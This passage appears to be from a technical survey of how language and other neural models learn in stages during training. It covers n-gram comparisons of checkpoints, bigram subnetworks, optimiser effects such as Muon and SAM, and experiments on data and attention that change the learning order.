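Natural sentences have different trees, and *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) extends the work to grammars in which the tree varies. A symbol can become either two or three others, so the last three tokens may be a group or a pair preceded by an unrelated token. Early in training, transformers used trigram statistics in both cases, although bigram statistics would have been better for the pairs. The loss then fell in further stages, each associated with the model learning to represent another hidden symbol.

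### More training and more data

Cagnetta and Wyart found the steps by comparing finished networks trained on different amounts of data, so the steps don't show what happens during a single training run. A network trained on 22,000 sequences may never find the third level, however long it trains, because random fluctuations in its data hide the correlations it needs.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, kept the data fixed and followed the network during training. They trained a transformer to fill in one hidden token in 16-token sequences, using about 260,000 sequences from a similar grammar. For comparison, they used belief propagation, which calculates the exact probability of each token when the rules are known, and versions of it that ignored all structure above a chosen level of the tree.

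The network's predictions first matched the versions with the least structure, then those that accounted for larger and larger blocks of tokens, and finally the exact answer. Its accuracy on data with the higher-level structure removed also changed in steps. This took around 1,000 passes through the data. A similar network that was instead given labels showing the symbol at the top of the tree needed only about 10.

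The network learns short-distance correlations before long-distance ones even when it has enough data for every level from the start. The data thresholds of Cagnetta and Wyart can't explain this order alone, because the fluctuations in a fixed dataset don't shrink during training. Stronger correlations may produce larger gradients, and a network may also have to learn the lower-level symbols before it can find the higher ones. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) draws a similar parallel between the stages its models go through during training and the effect of dataset size in grammars.

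In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on sequences generated by an artificial grammar. They trained some models on datasets of different sizes and others on a continuous supply of new sequences. As the dataset grew or training continued, the models' output followed the grammar's rules first for small groups of tokens and only later for whole sequences.

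Each level took about m times as many examples as the one before, rather than m² times as in Cagnetta and Wyart's formula. Favero and colleagues assumed that the network detects correlations with the hidden symbols it has already reconstructed. These are stronger than the correlations between distant tokens, so detecting them takes fewer examples.

They also trained a diffusion model on about 10 billion tokens of web text. After 100 million tokens, it produced strings of unrelated words. After a billion, some neighbouring words fitted together, but the sentences made no sense. By the end, the text stayed coherent over longer stretches. Correlations between distant tokens in the generated text grew in the same way. An image model likewise produced textures first, then parts of objects and finally whole scenes.

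The text model saw its training data only once, so every training step used new data. Its results therefore can't show whether the model learned long-distance structure late because it needed more steps or more examples. Researchers could separate these explanations by switching partway through training to text the model has already seen.

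## Language-model checkpoints compared with word-sequence counts

Researchers can test a model on ordinary sentences as well as on random text and clones, which nobody would write. They record the probability each saved checkpoint gives the next word and compare it with the probability estimated from n-gram counts in the training data.

### How the comparison works

An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it. To estimate the 5-gram probability of "tea" after "a cup of hot", researchers divide the number of times "a cup of hot tea" occurs by the number of times "a cup of hot" occurs. Many five-word sequences never occur, so researchers need a fallback. A common one, Stupid Backoff, drops the earliest word and multiplies the estimate from the shorter sequence by 0.4. If "a cup of hot tea" never occurs but "tea" follows "cup of hot" 15% of the time, the estimate is 0.4 ×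 0.15 = 0.06.

Researchers correlate the logarithms of the model's probabilities for thousands of words with the logarithms of the n-gram estimates. This correlation doesn't measure whether the probabilities match. For example, if the n-gram estimates for three words are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and the model's probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the correlation is exactly 1. A high correlation therefore means that the same words are likely or unlikely under both, even if the model hasn't learned the right frequencies.

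### Grammar tests and individual words

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) made an early version of this comparison using grammar. It tested checkpoints on 67 sets of sentence pairs. For example, a model passes one item if it gives "Galileo had talked to Bell" a higher probability than "This car had talked to Bell". Small GPT-2 models with different random seeds learned the 67 skills in much the same order. So did a larger GPT-2 model when compared with small ones that predicted text equally well.

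At first, a network did well on similar sets to a unigram model. This similarity soon faded, and the network came to resemble a bigram model more than any other n-gram model. Later it became less like all of them. Some scores got worse with training. A model can pass one set by preferring "she" to "herself", and Choshen and colleagues suggest that networks lose such rules as they become less like n-gram models.

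Very early in training, the networks were even more similar to a model that ignored word order. So the first context they used may have extended beyond the neighbouring word. This is compatible with the distributional simplicity bias, which doesn't favour neighbouring tokens over distant ones.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, used a finer measure than averages over 67 sets. They followed a million individual tokens through five GPT-2 training runs, with 222 checkpoints per run. The models' predictions were most similar to unigram frequencies at around step 1,000, then peaked in similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams, in that order.

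After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they produced sentences such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

A token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in when the models learned it. But Chang and colleagues counted a token as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from chance level to its lowest value, and this criterion can be misleading. They looked at 122 tokens that were among the earliest learned but also among the least likely given the previous four tokens. For 89% of these, the loss reached its lowest point in the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. An early drop in a token's loss may therefore reflect only its overall frequency, and later training can reverse the drop.

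### The same order in 1,418 model instances

Chang and colleagues studied one architecture at one size. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended the comparison to 1,418 model checkpoints.

| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Runs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | 55 | The Pile |
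| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | 8 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-RWKV | RWKV | 169 million | 6 | OpenWebText |
| Parc-Mamba | Mamba | 130 million | 6 | OpenWebText |

A transformer can use every earlier token in its context, while RWKV and Mamba carry forward a fixed-size summary as they process the text. To compare these architectures, Michaelov and colleagues trained the three Parc families themselves on the same text in the same order. They tested all the models on about 78,000 words, each from a different web sentence that appeared in neither training collection.

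In every model family, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by the correlations with longer n-grams in order of length. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models. Smaller models stayed closer to word frequencies, perhaps because they have less capacity to learn more complex patterns.

The three Parc architectures also made similar predictions. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two of these models at the same step was at least 0.93. The order of learning therefore doesn't seem to depend on attention, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause. But the Parc models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so larger RWKV and Mamba models could behave differently later in training.

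The timing was much less consistent than the order. Larger Pythia models generally moved through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the larger Open-GPT2 model was slower than the smaller one. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) examined 154 checkpoints of Pythia-70M and found that the correlation with word frequency peaked at 0.95 at step 128, after about 268 million tokens. The GPT-2 models of Chang and colleagues peaked at a later step but after far fewer tokens, about 33 million. The number of steps or tokens alone therefore isn't enough to tell which stage a new training run has reached.

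The step at which a model most resembles bigram statistics also depends on the measure. Pythia's correlation with bigrams on real sentences peaks near step 1,000, hundreds of steps after its loss on random bigram text is lowest.

### What 98% of the variance means

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from three quantities at once:

- the word's frequency
- its 5-gram probability
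- its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, calculated from word embeddings

They used linear regression to fit the model's log-probabilities with a weighted sum of frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning. The weight on frequency rose sharply early in training, then fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose. Both eventually levelled off. Similarity in meaning gained weight early and kept it, even after the regression had accounted for the other two quantities. The similarity measure uses the whole preceding context, so it can reflect links between distant words that 5-grams miss.

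At the peak of the frequency stage, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then fell but stayed above 50%, even in the largest models. The results were almost the same on words not used to fit the regression.

These percentages don't measure how much of a model's ability comes from simple rules. The highest ones come from early checkpoints, which mostly output repeated common words. Word probabilities also vary widely, and much of that variation is the difference between common and rare words.

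Suppose the log-probabilities, measured in bits, have a variance of 16. If the regression explains 98% of it, the remaining variance is 0.32, so a typical error is about 0.57 bits, or a factor of 1.5 in probability. If it explains 50%, the remaining variance is 8, and a typical error is about 2.8 bits, or a factor of seven. A factor of seven is easily enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so almost all of a model's knowledge of facts could lie in the unexplained half.

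The benchmark results are consistent with this. The fit fell most in the largest Pythia models late in training, when they were already outperforming the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models begin to do well on such tests only after the stages when their predictions most resemble those of n-grams.

Frequency also kept a positive weight late in training, even with 5-gram probability in the regression. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models still give common words too much probability relative to their 5-gram probability. This may not be a mistake. If "a cup of hot" occurs only three times in the training data, the counts of the words that follow it are unreliable, and a sensible prediction would also take overall word frequency into account.

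### Overlapping counts and missing sequences

The n-gram probabilities are related to one another. A common word tends to have high unigram and bigram probabilities, so the predictions of a model that used only unigrams would still correlate somewhat with bigram probabilities. The order in which the correlations peak is therefore more informative than the size of any single correlation.

Even a high correlation doesn't show that a model uses n-gram counts. N-grams describe real text fairly well, so any good predictor will partly agree with them. For example, a model might predict "York" after "New" because the pair is common, or because the article is about Manhattan. Chang and colleagues note that a model can have the same loss on a word at two points in training but reach its prediction in different ways. Choshen and colleagues also found that a 5-gram model and a network could have about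 the same average grammar score but do well on different test sets.

N-grams also become too sparse to be useful as n grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. The Pile contains about 300 billion tokens, so nearly all possible five-token sequences are missing from it. For longer sequences, the backoff rule would more and more often return estimates based on shorter ones. The studies count sequences only up to n = 5, but the models may later learn statistics of much higher order.

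Like the random bigram text, these comparisons use only neighbouring tokens, so the order of the peaks could reflect a preference for fewer tokens, nearer tokens, or both.

### Evidence from other open models

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, added 22 Gemstone models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, trained on another text collection, Dolma. They mainly tested how well checkpoints predict how long people look at each word. In the Gemstone, Pythia and Open-GPT2 models, the checkpoints most similar to n-grams generally also predicted reading time best.

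Most of this work is on English, and Biderman and colleagues warn against generalizing findings about English models to all language models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and examined 40 checkpoints of each. After early training, the models' predictions moved away from n-gram statistics on all three sets of test texts.

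This supports the later drift in a second language, but not the exact order of the peaks. Zhu and colleagues counted their n-grams in Chinese Wikipedia instead of the models' training data. The link with reading time was also less general. It held for news reports and encyclopedia-style passages, but for a detective novel, most models' checkpoints tended to predict reading time worse when they were more similar to trigrams.

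The OLMo models would be a natural next test because their developers publish both the training data and many checkpoints, but nobody seems to have replicated the result on them directly yet. The earliest stages may be hard to see because the first public checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B comes after a billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). Pythia-70M was already well past its unigram peak after that many tokens.

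A separate release of early OLMo-2 1B checkpoints starts at step 0. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) gives its spacing as 1,000 steps, which is about 2 billion tokens. If OLMo-2 learned on Pythia's schedule, the unigram stage would fall entirely between the first two checkpoints, and the second checkpoint would already be near the bigram peak.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes checkpoints from partway through training as relatively rare, even though finished models are plentiful. The companies behind the strongest current models don't release these checkpoints, so outside researchers can't check whether those models go through the same stages. The largest model in the comparisons above has 12 billion parameters.

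### A small subnetwork that predicts from one token

To go beyond correlations, Chang and Bergen (*Bigram Subnetworks*, 2025) looked inside trained Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of weights that could make bigram predictions when all the other weights in the layers were set to zero.

They kept the trained weights fixed and learned a mask value between 0 and 1 for each one, except the token embeddings, output embeddings and normalisation weights. The loss penalised both the share of weights kept and the difference between the masked model's predictions and the true bigram probabilities. The procedure gradually pushed every mask value towards 0 or 1, until each weight was either removed or kept.

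In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the maskable weights, about 1.4 million of 805 million, had a correlation of 0.96 with bigram predictions, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The first layer's MLP contained more of the subnetwork's weights than any other part of the model. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so an MLP can compute it even though it processes each position separately.

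Chang and Bergen also removed the subnetwork from the full model. The model's loss rose sharply, and its output became a single common token, repeated. Removing a random set of weights of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. They had also trained another subnetwork to imitate the full model using as few weights as possible. The two subnetworks shared 15 times as many weights as expected by chance.

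They then repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The subnetworks matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were most similar to bigrams. So the model kept getting better at representing bigrams after its predictions had begun to move away from them. A falling correlation with bigrams doesn't mean that the model has lost that representation.

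The subnetwork remained at the end of training but was less compact. With 500,000 weights, the correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000, the last checkpoint. The subnetwork had also spread further into the attention layers, which held 18% of its weights by the end. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training may have partly reused the original weights for more complex predictions.

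However, the search method can find subnetworks that training didn't create. With no penalty on size, it found one with a correlation of 0.90 in a Pythia-1B model whose weights were all random. When the researchers gave the random model trained token and output embeddings, the correlation rose to 0.986, close to the fully trained model's 0.987. Much of the bigram information therefore seems to be in the embeddings, and finding a subnetwork doesn't prove that the layers learned to predict bigrams.

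The removal experiment is better evidence that the trained model depends on these weights, but the weights may also have other functions in the full model. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it.

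## Experiments that change or remove the order

The order in which a model learns could come from the data, the model or the training method. To find out which, researchers change one and keep the others fixed. In the solvable models, larger initial weights merge the steps. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can remove the steps.

### An optimiser that learns every direction at the same speed

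Gradient descent moves the weights furthest in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, removes this difference. It splits the gradient of each weight matrix into independent directions, each with a singular value, and sets all the nonzero singular values to one. If the singular values were 10, 1 and 0.1, gradient descent would move 100 times as far along the first direction as along the third, while Muon would move equally far along all three. In practice, Muon uses a running average of recent gradients and a fast method that sets the singular values only approximately to one.

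Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, examined how this affects the order of learning. For their theory, they used a simplified Muon, with exact singular values and no running average, on the two-matrix linear network that Saxe and colleagues had solved. Gradient descent learns each direction along a logistic curve, in a time roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the direction's strength in the data. With simplified Muon, the direction's learned strength is t² at time t until it reaches s at time √s. The table uses a starting value of one millionth for gradient descent and zero for Muon. The two methods have different units of time, so times can only be compared within a column.

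| Strength s | Gradient descent, halfway | Simplified Muon, halfway | Simplified Muon, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

With Muon, the weaker directions finish first only because their final strengths are smaller. At time 0.5, all three directions have a strength of 0.25, which is the full final strength of the weakest but only 6% of that of the strongest. The run doesn't pass near any saddle points, so the loss has no plateaus.

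The effective rank, calculated from the singular values of the learned matrix, can move in opposite directions in two runs that reach the same solution. Under Muon, it starts at 3 and falls to 1.95. Under gradient descent, it drops to about 1 and then rises, as in the linear Barlow Twins model, reaching 1.95 here.

With simplified Muon, the strongest direction would still finish first in the linear Barlow Twins model with an aligned start, but all the directions would grow at the same time instead of one after another. Each strength would increase at the same constant speed until it reached 1/√γ, where γ is the direction's eigenvalue. For eigenvalues of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, this takes 1, 1.4 and 3.2 units of time.

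Dragutinović and colleagues found something similar in linear attention, a simplified form of attention that is easier to analyse. Their model learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. With gradient descent from small weights, it learns one attention head at a time. For long inputs, the time to learn the head for a data direction with eigenvalue λ is about 1/(λ²ε) with gradient descent, where ε is the initial weight, and about λ^(−1/3) with simplified Muon. With ε = 0.01, gradient descent takes about 100 time units for an eigenvalue of 1 and 400 for an eigenvalue of 0.5, while simplified Muon takes about 1 and 1.26.

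### When losing the order helps and when it hurts

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks with the full version of Muon. In one experiment, they added a bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit. A network could classify these images by the digit's shape or by the pixel's position. To see which it used, they tested it on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

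A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of data, relied on shape alone for much longer than one trained with the Muon optimiser. By the end of training, the SGD network still relied more on shape, but the Muon network relied more on the pixel. The optimiser changed which feature dominated the network's answers, although simple classifiers could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network.

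The better optimiser depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was dim, shape was the stronger feature, and SGD was more accurate on digits without the extra pixel because it tended to learn the strongest feature first. When the pixel was very bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

Losing the order was more harmful in a task with a hidden common structure. A linear network had seven inputs and seven outputs, connected through one shared layer. Each input had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into a particular vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairs. The network learned these 14 perfectly with either SGD or simplified Muon, but it got the other 35 right only with SGD.

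A pathway shared by many combinations receives larger gradients than one used by a single combination, so under gradient descent the shared solution grows faster and becomes the one the network uses. Muon removes this advantage, so the network can memorise each combination separately instead.

The third experiment used a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. Each sequence had a fixed skip. For example, a skip of 2 gave 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on. Training covered skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the transformer did almost as well on the unseen skip of −2 as on the skip of 2. It did poorly on −2 when trained with Muon, and also when trained with Adam or AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models.

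This last result depends on the training setup. The SGD transformer also failed on the unseen skip when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, normalised the values between layers or added MLP layers. Ordinary language models have all three features, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

Dragutinović and colleagues also tried to restore the order artificially. Introducing the skips in stages didn't help Muon. Letting the weights start changing in stages helped AdamW, although how well this worked varied a lot with the learning rate.

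### Muon and Adam in language models

Developers now use Muon to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two optimisers on GPT-2-style models with 124 million and 354 million parameters. The Muon models were more robust to corrupted text and adapted better to new tasks. Their hidden states also had a higher effective rank, as we would expect if Muon learns directions more evenly.

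These results are evidence against simply extrapolating from the toy tasks, where Muon often generalised worse. But the evidence is mixed. Dragutinović and colleagues cite another group's finding that GPT-2 memorises more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. In one set of pretraining runs in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), Muon also reached only a marginally lower loss than AdamW.

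Comparisons of finished models don't show whether Muon changes the order of learning in real pretraining. Researchers could check by training matched models with Adam and Muon, saving many early checkpoints and comparing their predictions with n-gram counts.

Unlike gradient descent, Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, and its effect on singular values is hard to calculate. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, behaves exactly like simplified Muon in a linear network with diagonal matrices. But EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, and Pythia still resembled a unigram model first, then a bigram model, then models of longer n-grams. The order of statistics may therefore persist under an optimiser that weakens the order of directions, although this argument combines a highly simplified theory with measurements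 of real models.

### Slowing the early directions and repeating the late examples

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) modifies gradient descent in another way. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Researchers designed it to find solutions where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much.

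Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analysed SAM in the linear-attention model. If v is the weight of the head that is learning a direction with eigenvalue λ, its early growth is, in suitable units of time,

Gradient descent: dv/dt = λ²v²

SAM: dv/dt = λ²v(v − k)

where k is proportional to the length of the uphill move. They proved that SAM makes the learning times of different directions more even, provided k is smaller than the initial weights.

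The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be tiny. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, v starts at 0.01, k is 0.005, and we time each direction until its v reaches 0.1 × λ^(−1/3). The second direction takes 4.09 times as long as the first with gradient descent and 4.07 times as long with SAM. SAM also makes both directions grow more slowly. In simulations of full training, however, SAM spaced the loss drops more evenly and reached a lower test loss.

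A version of SAM for language models needed twice the memory and about six times the training time of AdamW. Gangavarapu and colleagues therefore tried to get a similar effect by changing the data. They briefly trained Pythia-70M on 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions and grouped the examples by how the model's loss on each one changed. They put about 38% of the examples in the group that the model learned more slowly, and repeated those examples when fine-tuning four larger models.

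This raised accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 18% in relative terms, and it helped with both AdamW and Muon. In a control, repeating the same number of random examples made little difference, and repeating easy examples lowered accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from extra training steps alone. But for the large models, Gangavarapu and colleagues reported only accuracy, not the order in which the models learned, so the gain may have come from hard problems being more useful training data.

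### Training data that decide which rule wins

Changing the data can also change what a model learns, even if its performance on familiar examples stays the same. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is hierarchical. It moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

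All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. Qin and colleagues also trained the models to copy statements, and they varied the grammar of these statements. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example. In others, any extra clause came at the end, so the subject was usually close to its verb.

They trained 50 models with different random seeds on each version of the data. None of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule when the data had no interrupted statements, but most did when all the copied statements were interrupted. Every model scored 100% on new examples of the familiar kinds, whichever rule it had learned.

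When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the result depended on the random seed. Some models settled on the hierarchical rule and scored about 100% on sentences that distinguished the rules, while others settled on the linear rule and scored about 0%. The rest kept swinging between the two rules during training, even though their training loss was stable.

The variety of the statements also affected what the models learned. In data that favoured the hierarchical rule, models that saw fewer than five sentence structures memorised them and couldn't apply the rule to new ones. Training was unstable with about 5 to 20 structures, and models reliably settled on the rule with 50 or more.

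Qin and colleagues conclude that a model moves gradually from the linear to the hierarchical rule only if its training data support both. Otherwise, it learns one rule straight away. The usual progression from simple to complex may therefore depend on natural text containing evidence for both kinds of rule.

The differences between seeds are compatible with the consistent order of n-gram stages that Michaelov and colleagues found, because they compared models on ordinary web sentences, where different rules often lead to the same prediction. Qin and colleagues chose test sentences on which the rules lead to different predictions. But their artificial language had only 72 words, so results may vary less between seeds in models trained on large amounts of natural text.

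### Suppressing an attention pattern

A feature that appears early might be necessary for later ones, or it might just happen to come first. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this in BERT, a masked language model. In a normal run, some attention heads abruptly start to focus on grammatically linked words, such as a noun and the adjective that describes it, at the start of a steep drop in the loss. The model's scores on grammar tests jump soon afterwards.

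Chen and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to identify the linked words, and added a term to the loss that penalised attention between them. When they kept the penalty throughout training, grammar scores never jumped and the model ended with a higher loss. This is stronger evidence than the order alone that the attention pattern supports grammatical ability. But the penalty may also block other useful information that passes between the same words, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate grammar.

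The penalised model's loss dropped sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than the steep drop in the normal run, which suggests that the model had found another strategy. Chen and colleagues argue that this strategy normally competes with the attention pattern.

They therefore tried suppressing the pattern only briefly. A model penalized for the pattern during the first 3,000 steps did better at step 100,000 than one trained normally, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models did worst if the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was emerging, and if it continued past that point, the attention pattern took a long time to recover. When the pattern was instead encouraged from the start, the model improved faster early on but ended up worse.

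So an early feature can be necessary for one later ability but hinder another. Edelman and colleagues found that the unigram solution similarly delayed the bigram one.

### Parity, where simple statistics give no help

In a parity task, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. With two relevant bits, the answer is "odd" for 01 and 10 and "even" for 00 and 11. If the bits are random, knowing only one of them doesn't help, because both answers remain equally likely. However many bits are relevant, a statistic that leaves out any of them gives no information about the answer.

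Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained a transformer and an MLP on labelled examples to compute the parity of about half the bits in each input. The networks had to discover which bits were relevant. When eight of 16 bits are relevant, there are 12,870 possible sets of relevant bits. Both networks solved this case from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible inputs. Networks can therefore learn a high-order statistic without first learning a useful lower-order one.

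Whether a network learns parities in a reasonable time depends on the network and the training schedule. With 10,000 training steps and 80,000 examples, the MLP could learn parities on 22-bit inputs, but the transformer did worse than with 8,000 examples. When every batch contained new examples, the transformer failed on inputs longer than 10 bits. The transformer was learning too slowly rather than overfitting. With 80,000 examples of 18 bits, its accuracy was near 50% even on the training data, but it reached 100% when Paren trained it for ten times as many steps.

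Paren also found that the transformer learned well if it saw only a tenth of the data for the first 90% of training and the full dataset after that. The comparison with the MLP is less clear because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

Parity on random bits is harder to learn than most natural tasks because it has no intermediate steps. By contrast, Bardone and colleagues showed that when hidden variables are correlated, a denoiser can use a second-order direction to find a fourth-order one.

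The choice of activation function, the nonlinear function between layers, also affects which functions a network learns easily. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLUs with activation functions optimised for each dataset. This hardly improved accuracy in image classification, where the best activation functions looked much like common ones. For tabular data and for predicting numbers, the new functions raised accuracy by helping networks learn outputs that changed more sharply between inputs. The tests used labelled data and mostly compared trained networks, so they show that the bias towards simple functions depends on the model's design, but they don't show whether the order of learning also changes.

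### Simple patterns or common ones?

Biderman and colleagues suggest that models may learn some patterns first because those patterns are common, rather than because they are simple. If so, the apparent preference for simplicity would come largely from the data.

In text, simple patterns are more common partly because a phrase can't occur more often than any part of it. For example, "cup of tea" can't occur more often than "of tea", which can't occur more often than "tea". A model that learned sequences strictly in order of frequency would therefore tend to learn single words before pairs and pairs before triples, even without any preference for low-order statistics. Chang and colleagues found that a token's frequency is closely linked to when a model learns it, which also fits this explanation.

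Paren's experiments partly separate the two explanations. One dataset contained five simple features that each gave the right answer 60% of the time, and one parity feature that was present in every example and always right, however many bits it had. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the parity feature once it had ten or more bits, except when the other features were extremely simple. Complexity therefore mattered even when the feature's frequency and reliability stayed the same.

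Someone who favours the frequency explanation could reply that longer parities also make each pattern rarer. A 6-bit feature has three relevant bits, so each combination of their values appears in 1 in 8 examples, compared with 1 in 32 for a 10-bit feature, which has five relevant bits.

A cleaner experiment would set frequency and complexity independently. For example, researchers could create artificial text from two symbols and two marker tokens. After the first marker, the next symbol would copy one earlier symbol. After the second, it would depend on the parity of three earlier symbols. They would then vary how often each marker appears and record which rule a next-token model learns first.

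The simple rule has two cases and the complex one has eight. To make each case of the complex rule more common than each case of the simple one, the second marker would have to appear more than four times as often as the first. If the model still learned the simple rule first, frequency alone could not explain the order. If it learned the complex rule first as soon as that rule's cases became more common, simplicity would have little influence of its own.

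Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Paren varied complexity while keeping reliability fixed, but used labelled data. Qin and colleagues varied how common the complex sentences were, but focused on which rule the model ended up using rather than which it learned first. Biderman and colleagues proposed the frequency explanation but did not test it.

The solvable models suggest that both how common a pattern is and the order of its statistics affect when a model learns it. In Bardone and colleagues' denoiser, a pattern that appears in only some examples would produce a proportionally weaker average gradient. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a fourth-order direction in 100-dimensional data would then have to be about 100 times as common as a second-order one for the denoiser to learn both at the same time.

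## What can be inferred about a model's features midway through training

Someone watching a training run has only the loss curve, the checkpoints saved so far and whatever they can measure on those checkpoints. They usually can't repeat the run with another optimiser or dataset to see what changes. They might still forecast which embedding direction the model will learn next, count the directions it has already learned, work out which statistics it uses, or look for individual features.

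### Forecasting the next direction

In the linear Barlow Twins model, a direction grows exponentially long before it affects the loss, so two early measurements are enough to predict when it will appear. Suppose a direction's eigenvalue λ in the matrix C is 0.0001 at time 10 and 0.001 at time 12. Under the logistic equation, the ratio λ/(1 − λ) grows at the constant rate 8γ. It has grown tenfold in two units of time, so

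8γ = ln(10)/2 ≈ 1.15, or γ ≈ 0.144

When the direction is at half its final size, λ is 0.5 and the ratio is 1. At time 12 the ratio is about 0.001, so it must increase tenfold three more times to reach 1. That takes six units of time, so the direction should reach half its final size at about time 18.

| Time | λ | Contribution to the loss, (1 − λ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
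| 14 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Between times 10 and 12, learning this direction lowers the loss by only 0.002. The forecast is fairly sensitive to measurement error. If the second reading were 0.0008 instead of 0.001, the predicted time would be 18.9.

The word-embedding model of Karkada and colleagues would allow a fuller forecast. In that model, the variance v along each direction follows dv/dt = v(λ − v), so the early growth rate λ is also the final variance. The same two readings would imply that the variance levels off at about 1.15 and reaches half that value at about time 18.1.

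Nobody has established that such forecasts work for deep networks. Simon and colleagues checked predicted step times against a linear model, but for ResNets they claim only "good qualitative agreement". The forecast assumes a constant growth rate, but the kernel that sets this rate seems to have changed during training in their ResNets. If the rate in the example doubled at time 14, the direction would be half learned at time 16 instead of 18.

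Depth can also change the shape of the growth curve. In the supervised linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, a direction's strength u in a four-matrix network initially grows at a rate proportional to u^1.5, which is faster than exponential growth. If u rose from 0.0001 at time 10 to 0.001 at time 12 and its final value were 1, it would be half learned at about time 12.9, five units earlier than the forecast that assumes exponential early growth. A third reading at time 11 would help distinguish the two cases, since u would be about 0.00032 with exponential growth and 0.00023 in the four-matrix network.

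With standard settings, there may be little time to make a forecast, because the eigenvalues don't start near zero and there is no long stretch of clean exponential growth to measure.

### Counting directions to judge quality

Counting the directions a model has already learned requires fewer assumptions. Garrido and colleagues proposed their measure of effective rank, RankMe, to judge joint-embedding models without labels. Their argument starts with a linear model that predicts labels from embeddings. With four equally common classes, three directions can be enough to predict the labels perfectly, but a single direction leaves at least two thirds of the labels' variance unexplained. Extra directions can therefore raise the best possible accuracy on the training data until there are about as many directions as classes.

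Among 110 models trained on ImageNet with five methods and a range of settings, those with higher effective rank generally performed better than others trained with the same method, both on ImageNet and on other image datasets. Choosing settings by the highest rank instead of by labelled accuracy lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

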